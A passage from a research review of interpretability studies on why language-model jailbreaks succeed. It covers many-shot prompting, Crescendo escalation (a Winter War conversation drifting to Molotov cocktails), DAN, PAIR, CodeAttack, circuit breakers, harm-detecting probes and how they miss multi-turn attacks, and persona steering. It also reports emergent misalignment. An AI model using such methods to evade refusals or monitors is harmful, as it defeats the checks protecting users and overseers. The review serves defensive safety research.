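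Their equation for explicit fine-tuning adds up the gradients without dividing by $N$. With a sum, 16 examples would move the activation by 1.6 and 256 would move it by 25.6. Dherin and colleagues' simplified attention also produces a sum, which gives this version some theoretical support. But the approximation is valid only for small steps. Its error grows roughly with the square of the total step, so a step 16 times as large has about 256 times the error. A sum would explain the growth, but the approximation would be least reliable for the long prompts that make the attack effective.

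Standard attention offers another explanation. The weights a token gives to the text it reads add up to 1, so the examples and the rest of the prompt share a fixed total. Suppose the rest of the prompt receives as much attention as four examples. One example then receives 20% of the attention, 16 receive 80% and 256 receive 98%. The examples' influence grows quickly and then levels off, even though the model only averages what it retrieves from them. In Dherin and colleagues' regression experiments, the change each new example made to the implicit update did shrink towards zero as the context grew. But this pattern of growth comes from how attention divides its weight, and would occur whether or not the examples act like training.

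Chen and colleagues' success rates don't establish whether the examples act like temporary fine-tuning. As they increased the number of examples from 32 to 256, the rate on Qwen rose from 22% to 39.5%, while the rate on Llama peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples. Their main results list 39.5% and 63.5% for 32 examples, so it is unclear where growth stops. They also derive a defence from their theory, in which the defender adds one example of a refusal, but this defence could work for reasons other than the theory.

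### How real fine-tuning attacks compare

If this view is right, many-shot jailbreaks should resemble real fine-tuning attacks in more than the harmful answers they produce. But a fine-tuned model stays compromised in every conversation until someone restores its weights, while a many-shot jailbreak does not affect the activations in a new conversation without the examples. Chen and colleagues accept this difference and call the adaptation ephemeral.

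Prompt examples and fine-tuning are more alike in how their effects spread. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated requests, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a prompt can do this too. Models from the Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen families gave misaligned answers to harmless questions unrelated to the examples. This supports the second view, because a model that merely copied the examples' subject matter wouldn't behave this way.

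However, examples in a prompt don't always change a model's behavior as broadly as fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning on harmless facts that together identify a historical figure can lead a model to adopt that figure's values on other subjects. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, a LessWrong post, reproduces some of this broad change with examples in the prompt, but not for three of the original datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. The effect of Anthropic's harmful examples also did not always carry over from one category to another.

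In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misalignment across eight open-weight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often differed in which kinds they showed. A fair comparison between prompting and fine-tuning would therefore need to match the kinds of misalignment as well as the overall rates.

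The spread of misaligned answers to other subjects doesn't require an explanation based on training either. Afonin and colleagues attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context. Models gave fewer misaligned answers when told to prioritise safety and more when told to prioritise the context. The first view could also explain the spread, since a speaker who gives bad advice on one subject may well give it on others.

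The number of examples is harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning sets were similar in size to many-shot prompts. In *GradShield (2026)*, a study of defences against harmful fine-tuning, an undefended attack raised the success rate from 4% to 100%, well above the many-shot rates Anthropic reported for harmful requests to Claude 2.0. But an attacker who fine-tunes a model can set the size of the training steps, which isn't possible with a prompt, and can use each example many times, where a prompt normally presents it once.

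Fine-tuning can also weaken safety without any harmful examples. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism (2026)* reports that one pass through Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, substantially raised the harmfulness of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models. Because a model can refuse less often without having learned from harmful answers, similar behaviour after fine-tuning and jailbreaking is weaker evidence that the two share a mechanism.

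### Do the activations move the same way?

Zhao and colleagues steered each model against its refusal direction to get compliant answers, then fine-tuned the model to produce those answers. This left the harmfulness score at the last token of the request almost unchanged. If many-shot examples act like this fine-tuning, they should also leave that score almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues measured drift only at the last token of the prompt, so their results can't confirm or refute this prediction.

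The effect of fine-tuning on refusal is less clear. Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal representation was similarly stable, which is hard to reconcile with a drift at the end of the prompt. *GradShield*, by contrast, reports that a safety direction weakens during harmful fine-tuning while an affirmative direction strengthens. The two studies define their directions differently, so neither gives a clear standard for judging the many-shot drift.

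The most direct comparison of prompting with training uses harmless tasks. In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025) tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, first with examples in the prompt, then without them after fine-tuning on the same examples. They compared the outputs of the attention layers as the models answered 100 test questions from several datasets, including sentiment and news classification. The two sets of activations were not well aligned, especially in the middle layers, where the researchers expect a model to process the examples as a group.

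The answers differed too, especially in the probabilities the model assigned to them. With four examples of sentiment in financial news, Qwen3 4B was right 63.6% of the time when the examples were in the prompt and 67.4% after fine-tuning. But the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.12 with the prompt and 0.31 after fine-tuning.

Because both sets of activations depend heavily on the original weights, Mishra and colleagues also compared the changes to the weights. They trained some models to reproduce the activations that the examples had caused, and fine-tuned others in the ordinary way to produce the right answers. The two kinds of weight change were almost at right angles. This is the strongest evidence against treating in-context learning and ordinary fine-tuning as the same process.

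This result doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' narrower claim about a small gradient step. Mishra and colleagues trained their models to convergence, and small updates might resemble the effect of context more closely. They also altered weights in the attention layers, whereas Dherin and colleagues' identity changes the MLP. None of Mishra and colleagues' tasks used examples that conflicted with a trained habit of refusing.

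Few experiments directly compare prompting with fine-tuning, and no published one appears to use harmful examples. An experiment that did would put the same harmful examples in a chat model's prompt and in its training data, then compare how far and in what direction each moved the activations, both at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt. It would also need harmless examples of the same length to separate the effect of harmful answers from that of a long context.

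## Third view: the conversation makes the harmful answer look harmless

The previous two views attribute the change in the model to the harmful answers in a many-shot prompt, but an escalating conversation contains little or nothing harmful until near the end. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft studied one in which the user starts by asking how Finland defended itself in the Winter War of 1939–40. By the fourth turn, the model is explaining how Finnish soldiers made Molotov cocktails, although it refuses a direct request for a manual on making them.

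According to the third view, the model complies because its activations never leave the region typical of harmless text. No question is explicitly harmful, so the activations stay there and the model answers, and its answer becomes context for the next question. By the last turn, the conversation supplies everything the model needs for the harmful answer, and the model represents that answer as harmless too. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this a possible explanation. It matches the intuition of the three researchers who invented Crescendo, but two of them also worked on Bullwinkel's study, so the agreement isn't independent support.

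### Circuit breakers

Some of the evidence comes from the failure of a defence called circuit breakers. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves it able to write the harmful answer, so an attack only has to prevent the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models so that processing harmful text moves their activations away from their usual values. The output then breaks down, sometimes into gibberish.

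The fine-tuning uses two sets of text. One contains harmful answers. The other, the retain set, contains ordinary conversations and, for Llama 3, examples of refusal. Let $h$ be the original model's activation for some text and $h'$ the activation of the model in training. On harmful text, the training minimises

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h'}{|h|\,|h'|}\right)$$

which is the cosine similarity between the two activations, with negative values replaced by zero. On the retain set, it minimises the distance $|h - h'|$, so that the model's other behaviour stays the same.

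Suppose $h = (3, 4)$. At the start of training, $h'$ equals $h$, so their cosine is 1. Moving $h'$ to (4, 3) lowers the cosine only to 0.96. At (4, −3) the two vectors are at right angles, so the loss is zero and no longer changes $h'$. The later layers, which would have turned (3, 4) into a harmful sentence, now receive a vector with no component in the direction of $h$.

Zou and colleagues reasoned that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack elicits it, so the defence shouldn't need to anticipate particular attacks. They tested Llama 3 8B with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers reduced the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the attacker wrote the opening words of the harmful answer for the model, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later argued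 that such tests may overestimate the defence's robustness. Zou and colleagues claimed success only for single-turn conversations.

### The gap between single prompts and conversations

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks on both versions of Llama 3 8B. They made 20 attempts at each of ten harmful objectives, with a second language model writing the user's messages for up to ten turns. The attacks succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% against the one with circuit breakers. The defence therefore reduced successful Crescendo attacks by only about 16%, compared with about 90% for the attacks in Zou and colleagues' tests.

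This gap supports the third view because circuit breakers act on the activations of harmful text. If harmful answers always had the same activations, the defence would have stopped Crescendo's answers too. It usually didn't, so those answers must have activations unlike the ones it was trained to disrupt. But the third view also requires their activations to be close to those of harmless text, which doesn't follow from this result.

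The two percentages also come from tests with different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their automated judge didn't always apply their definition of success. Scoring 20 attempts per objective would give rates in multiples of 5%, but most of their rates for single objectives aren't, so some attempts seem to have gone uncounted.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, which tested the circuit-breaker model on 240 HarmBench requests. Six automated single-turn attacks together succeeded on 8.3% of the requests, while people who could hold a conversation with the model succeeded on 51.7%. The researchers warn against treating this as a direct comparison. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could try many approaches besides gradual escalation.

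The gap might exist because Zou and colleagues trained on short exchanges. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding harmful multi-turn dialogues to the circuit-breaker training. Crescendo's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 34% without the defence to 10% with it. Harmful answers in a conversation must therefore differ enough from harmless ones for training to find the difference, at least some of the time. But the retrained model also refused 36% of one set of harmless prompts, up from 8%, so some of the improvement may come from refusing more of everything. The starting rate of 34% is also far below the 64.2% that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured on the same model, so these rates depend heavily on who runs the attack and how.

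### One answer with more or less history

Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five Crescendo conversations to see how the model represents the harmful answers. They ran these attacks by hand against the circuit-breaker model and checked that each met their criteria for success. The attacks also work on the ordinary model.

The researchers kept the final answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation came before it. Let $p_i$ be the user's $i$th message and $r_i$ the model's reply, in a conversation of $n$ turns. For each $k$ from 1 to $n$, they gave the model the last $k$ turns,

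$$p_{n-k+1},\ r_{n-k+1},\ \ldots,\ p_n,\ r_n$$

and recorded the activations at the tokens of $r_n$. With $k = 1$, the model sees only the last question and its answer. With $k = n$, it sees the whole conversation. The words of the answer are the same each time, so any change in their activations must come from the earlier text.

To tell whether those activations looked harmful, they then trained a neural-network probe for each version of the model to distinguish tokens in harmful answers from tokens in harmless ones. They used 2,400 single-turn exchanges from each of Zou and colleagues' two sets as training data. The probes correctly classified 99.7% of test tokens for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the circuit-breaker model. The researchers appear to have divided the data token by token. If so, tokens from the same answer could be in both the training and test sets and inflate these scores.

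As the conversation history grew, the probes on both models classified a smaller share of the answer's tokens as harmful. The share usually dropped sharply when the history went from one turn to two. The exception was a conversation about converting a firearm, which the researchers suggest may lie outside the range of harmful examples in the training data. With the full conversation, the tokens lay closer to the harmless data than to the harmful. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request and kept the same answer, the share classified as harmful rose significantly.

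They also plotted the activations in two dimensions. For the circuit-breaker model, the answer's tokens mostly overlapped with the harmless cluster when the answer followed the full conversation, but moved towards the harmful cluster when it followed the direct request. The plot for the ordinary model is much less clear. Its two axes capture only 6.7% of the variation in the activations, and even the harmful and harmless training data barely separate.

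The result for the circuit-breaker model is partly due to the researchers choosing conversations in which the attack succeeded. Fine-tuning had pushed that model's activations for the two training sets apart, so a probe trained on those sets largely detects whether the circuit breakers have activated. They don't activate in a successful attack, or the answer would break down, so a harmless reading after the full conversation is almost guaranteed. The same trend is better evidence in the ordinary model, which has no circuit breakers.

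### Does the probe detect harmlessness?

Bullwinkel and colleagues doubt that their probes measure only harmfulness. They trained the probes on single exchanges, which differ from conversations in many other ways, including length, subject and tone. They acknowledge that the readings may reflect some such difference rather than how the model represents harm.

The high accuracy on test data doesn't settle this, because harmful answers and ordinary conversations usually concern different subjects. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. A harmful request could score above its partner but below the harmless requests in other pairs, so no single threshold separated the two groups well. A Crescendo answer about Finnish soldiers may likewise score as harmless because the earlier turns make it resemble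 a history lesson.

Probes can also miss harm that other probes find in the same model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of short attacks, 63% of multi-turn attacks and 99% of attacks in very long prompts. A probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and was trained on long prompts, missed 29% of the multi-turn attacks and 1% of the long ones. The harm signal was therefore present in most of the cases that the first probe missed. These results are only loosely comparable to those for Crescendo, because averaging dilutes the signal with harmless tokens, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues' probes classify each token of the answer separately.

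One of Zou and colleagues' experiments supports the probes. As an alternative to circuit breakers, they trained a network of the same size on the same kind of data, and stopped the model whenever the network flagged a token in its answer. Across five tests on Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average success rate of single-turn attacks from 32.6% to 6.8%. Those attacks were also unlike the training data, but the network detected most of the harmful answers. An unfamiliar prompt alone therefore doesn't make a harmful answer look harmless to such a probe. Escalation seems to have a further effect, though a direct test would have placed a harmless conversation of the same length before the answer.

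### From a fixed answer to a developing conversation

In the third view, the model stays in a harmless region from one turn to the next. The experiment doesn't follow that process, because it fixes one answer and varies the history before it. In a real four-turn conversation, the model reads turn 1, then turns 1 and 2, and so on. In the experiment, it reads turn 4, then turns 3 and 4, and so on, with the opening question added last. Each step adds earlier text, which is usually more innocent, so the harmful share could fall even if harm became steadily more visible as the real conversation advanced. The researchers report no readings for the earlier answers, so the claim that those answers stay in the harmless region is an inference.

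The sharp drop from one turn to two has another possible cause. The last question in a Crescendo conversation often depends on what came before. In the Finnish example, the user ends by asking how "they" made "them", which can't be understood on its own. Adding a turn makes the question intelligible and also gives it a more innocent setting, and the experiment can't separate these effects.

By the time the answer's tokens exist, the model has already started to comply. The activations at those tokens can help explain why the model doesn't stop partway through and why circuit breakers fail to activate, but not why it starts to answer. That depends on activations at the prompt's tokens, such as those Zhao and colleagues studied. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't measure these, and they didn't steer activations to test whether making an answer look more harmful would stop the model from writing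 it.

Other jailbreaks suggest that compliance doesn't require a harmless-looking answer. *HARC* measured successful single-turn attacks along harmfulness and refusal directions. With DAN, a persona prompt, and PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request, the model kept answering even though both signals were strong in the answer's tokens, much as in ordinary harmful text. The harmless appearance of Crescendo's answers may therefore matter more for getting past circuit breakers than for getting past refusal. However, *HARC* used directions and Bullwinkel and colleagues used neural-network probes, so the results may not be directly comparable.

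Husieva and Alvarez, whose own measurements support the opposite conclusion, also criticise the study for using only five handmade attacks, one model and one kind of escalation.

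## Fourth view: the model registers the harm but does not refuse

In the fourth view, the model's activations still distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one, but this no longer leads to a refusal. The third view instead holds that the harm in an escalating conversation never becomes visible inside the model. Zhao and colleagues had already found single prompts that lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score stayed high. Husieva and Alvarez looked for the same pattern in conversations of up to ten turns.

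### Measuring harm turn by turn

The researchers ran the attack frameworks Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming against Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o served as the attacker and made 20 attempts at each goal. The goals came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. The frameworks also produced ordinary dialogues for the harmless goals, for comparison with the attacks. For testing, the researchers took 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection, choosing ones unlike the first set.

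At each turn, the model received the conversation in one of four versions. The first kept every earlier turn. The second kept only the attacker's current message. The third replaced the attack with harmless filler turns and then stated the goal outright, to test whether a request's position in a conversation matters by itself. The fourth merged the whole conversation into one user message.

The researchers then computed four directions, each a difference of means. Three of them contrast harmful with harmless goals at the last token of the attacker's message:

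- The single-request direction uses the goals on their own.
- The filler direction uses the same goals after harmless filler turns.
- The conversation direction uses the final turn of a full attack or a full harmless dialogue.

The outcome direction instead contrasts successful attacks with failed ones at the end-of-turn token after the message. It serves as a proxy for a refusal direction.

To test a direction, they calculated its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three harmful examples score 5, 3 and 2, and three harmless ones score 4, 1 and 0. The harmful example scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

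Harmful conversations were hard to tell from harmless ones in the early turns and much easier in the middle and late turns. This separation increased most along the conversation direction, and the increase was clearer in Crescendo and ActorAttack than in X-Teaming. The paper charts these values as medians across eight layers, and its text describes them without giving numbers. The abstract places the increase at the end-of-turn token, but the methods section defines all three harmfulness directions at the last token of the message.

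The full history gave the best separation, and removing earlier turns generally lowered the AUROC, so the signal depends on more than the latest message. The signal was strongest in the middle and late layers. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that these attacks don't succeed by suppressing the model's representation of harm. They suggest that a model may represent a conversation as harmful well before the attack succeeds.

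### Why the score might rise

The researchers themselves offer the simpler explanation that later messages may just state the harmful intent more explicitly. Escalation attacks are designed to do this, so some increase is almost guaranteed. But the increase still counts against the idea that the harm stays hidden until the end. If the activations change as the attacker's words become more explicit, the model has the information it would need to refuse.

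Topic could also contribute. The training goals come in pairs on the same topic, but the test goals don't. The harmful test goals include smuggling ivory and forging financial records, while the harmless ones include cooking a turkey and Napoleon's invasion of Russia. A conversation reveals more about its topic as it continues, so a direction that partly tracks criminal subject matter would separate the two groups better in later turns, even if it did not track whether a request is harmful.

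Another difficulty is that scores at the last token of the message can depend heavily on which word or punctuation mark ends the request, as the study of identically trained models found. If late attack messages tend to end differently from harmless ones, for example with a full stop instead of a question mark, that alone would improve the separation. The researchers did not control for this.

A direction computed from one framework's conversations worked best on that framework, less well on the others, and worst where X-Teaming was involved. The directions from Crescendo and ActorAttack were the most similar, while X-Teaming's was closer to perpendicular to both. Husieva and Alvarez infer that harm occupies a broad region of activation space and that each attack follows a different path through it.

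All three frameworks pursued the same goals, so if the conversation directions captured only the harm in those goals, they should have been similar. Each direction may also have captured the style of its framework's attacks, such as ActorAttack's references to fictional characters. The signal that becomes easier to detect over the turns would then partly be the attack's style. Each direction partly worked on other frameworks, which suggests that the frameworks share something. This could be harm or a style common to all attacks that GPT-4o writes.

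### Successful and failed attacks

The fourth view has two parts, that the model registers the harm and that this signal has little to do with whether it refuses. A rising harm signal supports only the first part. The evidence for the second is the weak cosine similarity between the harmfulness and outcome directions.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, the first measuring harmfulness and the second measuring refusal. If attacks succeed by hiding the harm, successful ones might average (1, 1) and failed ones (5, 4). Subtracting the failed average from the successful one gives an outcome direction of (−4, −3), whose cosine with the harmfulness direction, (1, 0), is −0.8. If attacks succeed by suppressing refusal alone, successful ones might average (5, 1) and failed ones (5, 4). The outcome direction is then (0, −3), and its cosine with the harmfulness direction is 0. The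 measured cosines were weak, which is closer to the second case.

However, a bad measurement would also produce a weak cosine. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so an outcome direction that was mostly noise would look unrelated to harmfulness. The outcome direction did vary more between models and frameworks than the harmfulness directions did. The two kinds of direction also come from different tokens, which could reduce their similarity for reasons unrelated to safety.

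The outcome direction may not measure refusal. A judge scored each attack's final answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as success. An attack can fail because the model refused or because it gave a vague or useless answer. Crescendo deletes refused turns from the conversation and tries again, so its failed attempts are more likely to contain no refusal. The researchers call the direction refusal-related in the main text, but they say in the appendix that the results predict an attack's outcome and aren't a direct reading of refusal.

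The outcome direction also had a lower AUROC than the harmfulness directions, which Husieva and Alvarez take as a sign that refusal is less consistently represented. But the outcome direction has to separate two attacks on the same goal, only one of which succeeded. This is harder than separating an attack from an ordinary dialogue, as the harmfulness directions do, so the lower AUROC doesn't show that refusal is less consistently represented.

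### Three single-prompt attacks

*HARC* measures refusal more directly, but only in single-prompt attacks. It computes the harmfulness and refusal directions at the same two positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. It then scores successful attacks of three types: the DAN persona prompt, PAIR's rewritten requests, and CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

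In layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary harmful requests scored high on both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and harmless requests scored low on both. DAN kept the harmfulness score high and lowered the refusal score, as the fourth view predicts. PAIR's refusal score stayed high, but its harmfulness score was negative, below that of harmless requests. The researchers suggest that PAIR's rewriting makes a request resemble educational material. CodeAttack lowered both scores to near those of harmless requests.

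The fourth view fits one of the three attacks well. PAIR and CodeAttack hide the harm in the request, which is closer to the third view. The PAIR result is also hard to explain if the refusal score decides the model's behaviour, because the model answered despite a raised score. The paper says in one place that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, but in its results PAIR is an exception.

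The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were less distinct. DAN and PAIR both had moderate to high scores on the harmfulness and refusal directions, and only CodeAttack resembled harmless requests. The clearest example of the fourth view therefore comes from one kind of persona prompt on one model. It also depends on the layer, since the two directions are closely aligned in layer 12 of Llama and this method can't separate them there.

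The researchers next averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the answers and computed two more directions. They had obtained harmful answers by ablating the refusal direction. The new harmfulness direction was the mean for these harmful answers minus the mean for harmless ones. The new refusal direction was the mean for refusals minus the mean for the same harmful answers.

The answers to DAN and PAIR carried a strong harm signal on both models, and the answers to CodeAttack carried a moderate one. Even when an attack hid the harm in the request, some or all of the signal returned as the model wrote its answer. *HARC* argues that this is too late, because the model is already on course to comply once it has processed the prompt.

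That explanation is plausible, but the measurements don't establish it. The chart of the answers shows each type of attack at the token where its signal peaked, so a high score may last only briefly. The researchers also didn't test whether the model would refuse if they moved the signal earlier and left the prompt unchanged.

The strong refusal signal in the answers to DAN and PAIR is hard to interpret. The researchers defined the refusal direction by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so an answer that complies should score low. On Qwen, the high score may come from overlap between the two answer directions, which have a cosine of 0.69 in layer 27. That explanation is weaker on Llama, where the cosine is only 0.27. If a complying answer can score high for refusal, the score must reflect something besides the model's tendency to refuse.

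### Can the third and fourth views both be right?

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the answer in a Crescendo conversation looks more harmless as the history grows. Husieva and Alvarez found that the request in this kind of conversation becomes easier to recognise as harmful. These results are compatible because they concern different tokens. A model could register the harm in the final request and still have activations that look harmless while it writes the answer.

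The two studies also used different training data. Husieva and Alvarez's best direction came from whole conversations, and their single-request direction was less reliable on conversations, especially in the earlier layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on single exchanges, so the probes may have the same weakness and miss harm that a probe trained on conversations would find. The layers differed as well, since Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the ordinary Llama model only at its last layer.

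A less obvious difference is in the scoring. The probes classified each token as harmful or harmless, which requires a fixed threshold. AUROC uses no fixed threshold and measures only how consistently harmful examples score above harmless ones. Suppose a detector trained on single prompts classifies any score above 4 as harmful. In a long conversation, two harmful requests score 3 and 3.5, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 1. The detector would classify all four as harmless, but its AUROC would be a perfect 1. The two studies could therefore get seemingly opposite results even from the same activations.

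The views do conflict over why the model complies. The third view claims that the activations stay in a harmless region during both the request and the answer, but Bullwinkel and colleagues measured only the answer. The claim would be wrong if the harm signal were as strong at the final request as it is for a direct request that the model refuses. Husieva and Alvarez don't settle this, because a high AUROC shows only that harmful requests score above harmless ones, not that they reach the level at which the model normally refuses.

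A study could decide between the views by measuring both positions in the same successful conversations. It would need detectors trained on conversations, and direct requests that the model refuses as the standard for a strong signal. The possible results would have these implications:

| Harm signal at the final request | Harm signal in the answer | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | The third view is wrong, and probes trained on single exchanges missed the harm in the answer. |
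| Strong | Weak | The third view describes the answer correctly but doesn't explain why the model began to write it. The fourth view could. |
| Weak | Weak | The fourth view is wrong about these attacks. |
| Weak | Strong | The third view is right about the request and wrong about the answer. |

None of the three studies took both measurements in a conversation. *HARC* took both for single prompts and found the last row's pattern with PAIR on Llama and the first row's pattern with DAN. Circuit breakers work better against Crescendo when retrained on multi-turn dialogues, which hints that the answer contains more harm signal than the single-exchange probes detected.

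Even a strong signal at both positions wouldn't prove that the link from harm to refusal had failed, because the model may never have used that signal. Husieva and Alvarez describe their analysis as correlational and leave steering to future work. One test would be to add the harmfulness direction at the final turn of an escalating conversation. Zhao and colleagues made models refuse harmless single requests this way. If this restored refusal without also making the model refuse harmless conversations, the original harm signal was probably too weak, as the third view implies. If the model still complied, the fourth view would have much better support.

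The closest existing test concerns a different attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the answer. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied this attack on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that harm remained detectable. Adding the harm direction made the model refuse 71% to 83% of harmful requests again, but only by also making it refuse 40% to 50% of harmless ones.

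## Fifth view: the model stops acting as the assistant

The fourth view does not explain why a model that detects harm would fail to refuse. According to the fifth view, refusal is the behavior of one character. Pretraining exposes a model to many speakers, and later training teaches it to reply as one of them, a helpful and harmless assistant. A forger in a crime novel knows that forging passports is illegal and still explains how to do it. A model that continues the text as the forger will also explain it, however clearly its activations represent the harm.

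The fifth view is that a model's activations occupy a certain region while it acts as the assistant, and that a prompt or conversation that moves them out of that region makes harmful answers more likely. The first view also involves speakers, but it concerns what the model infers from examples. Lu and colleagues tested the fifth view on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that were larger than those in most of the other studies and didn't reason at length before answering.

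### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers began with 275 roles, from gamers and lawyers to oracles and hive minds. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. They used a second model to classify each response as fully playing the role, partly playing it while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all.

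The researchers then averaged the model's middle-layer activations over all the tokens in each role's responses. They separated responses in which the model fully played the role from those in which it partly did, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model. Principal component analysis showed that 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other.

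The models also answered the same questions without a role. With each component scaled so that its two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, the average of these default answers was within 0.03 of one end of the first component, beside the consultants. It was at least 0.27 from either end on each of the next nine components. Characters therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

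To measure this resemblance, Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the fully played role vectors from the mean default activation, which gives the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity to the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend using this subtraction for other models, where the first component might represent something else.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the default assistant averages (5, 2). An analyst averages (4, 2), an angel (1, 5) and a demon (1, −1). The mean of the three roles is (2, 2). Subtracting it from the assistant's average gives the axis, (3, 0), which points along the first entry. The assistant scores 5 on this axis, the analyst 4, and the angel and the demon both 1. The angel and the demon get the same score because they differ only in the second entry, which doesn't affect it.

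Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. The English version had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, so the result doesn't depend much on the choice of roles. Changing the language had a larger effect. Across 30 other languages, the cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, although two separately built Swahili axes had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. A language model translated all the prompts and no person checked the translations, so poor translations may account for part of the gap.

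### Characters before safety training

If safety training only selects a character, a model should already represent many characters before that training. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the responses the chat version had written and found nearly identical components in both versions. Because both read the same text, this shows that the base model tells the characters apart, but not that it would act as any of them.

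In a steering test, the researchers added the axis from chat models to the activations of the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B while the models continued openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant made the models write more often as therapists and consultants and less often as speakers with a religious purpose. The axis seems to start out as a direction for helpful human professions, and later training adds associations such as being an AI.

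Work on single traits supports this. *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for finding a persona vector, which is a direction for one trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers prompt a model to show the trait and then its opposite. A judge discards responses that are incoherent or don't show what the prompt asked for. The vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of remaining responses. Researchers use these vectors to steer models, monitor changes during fine-tuning and filter out training data that would encourage a trait.

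In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. A base model doesn't follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue the description. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet vectors from early checkpoints steered the finished chat model. Direct preference optimisation weakened the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors but didn't remove it.

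Safety training therefore seems to leave other characters available. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the writer nostalgebraist that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from its training data. That might explain why a prompt can displace the assistant easily. However, evidence that another character exists in the activations doesn't show that jailbreaks use it.

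### Steering against persona jailbreaks

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis controls which character a model plays, using 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher and lawyer. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, its normal answer was Qwen, a language model. When it was also steered away from the assistant, its answer was Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering gave Llama and Gemma a mystical, theatrical voice.

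The researchers then tested steering on their 1,100 persona jailbreaks, which cover 44 categories of harm and succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering. Steering towards the assistant, at a middle layer and at every token, lowered the success rate significantly. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, one prompt gave Llama the persona of an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Llama suggested vandalism and cyberattacks without steering, but boycotts and reporting violations to regulators when steered.

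This complicates the claim that refusal belongs to the assistant, because the model mostly went back to giving harmless answers rather than to refusing. The questions may partly explain this. An ordinary assistant could answer the one about businesses harmlessly, so it may normally do that instead of refusing. Testing requests that the model always refuses by default would show more clearly whether refusal also returns.

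Steering away from the assistant raised the success rate slightly, but most of the jailbreaks already worked, so there was little room for an increase. A better test would move activations along the axis without a persona prompt. If the model then answered plain harmful requests, distance from the assistant would be a cause of compliance on its own. Lu and colleagues also used the axis for a defence called activation capping, which stops activations from falling below a set point on the axis.

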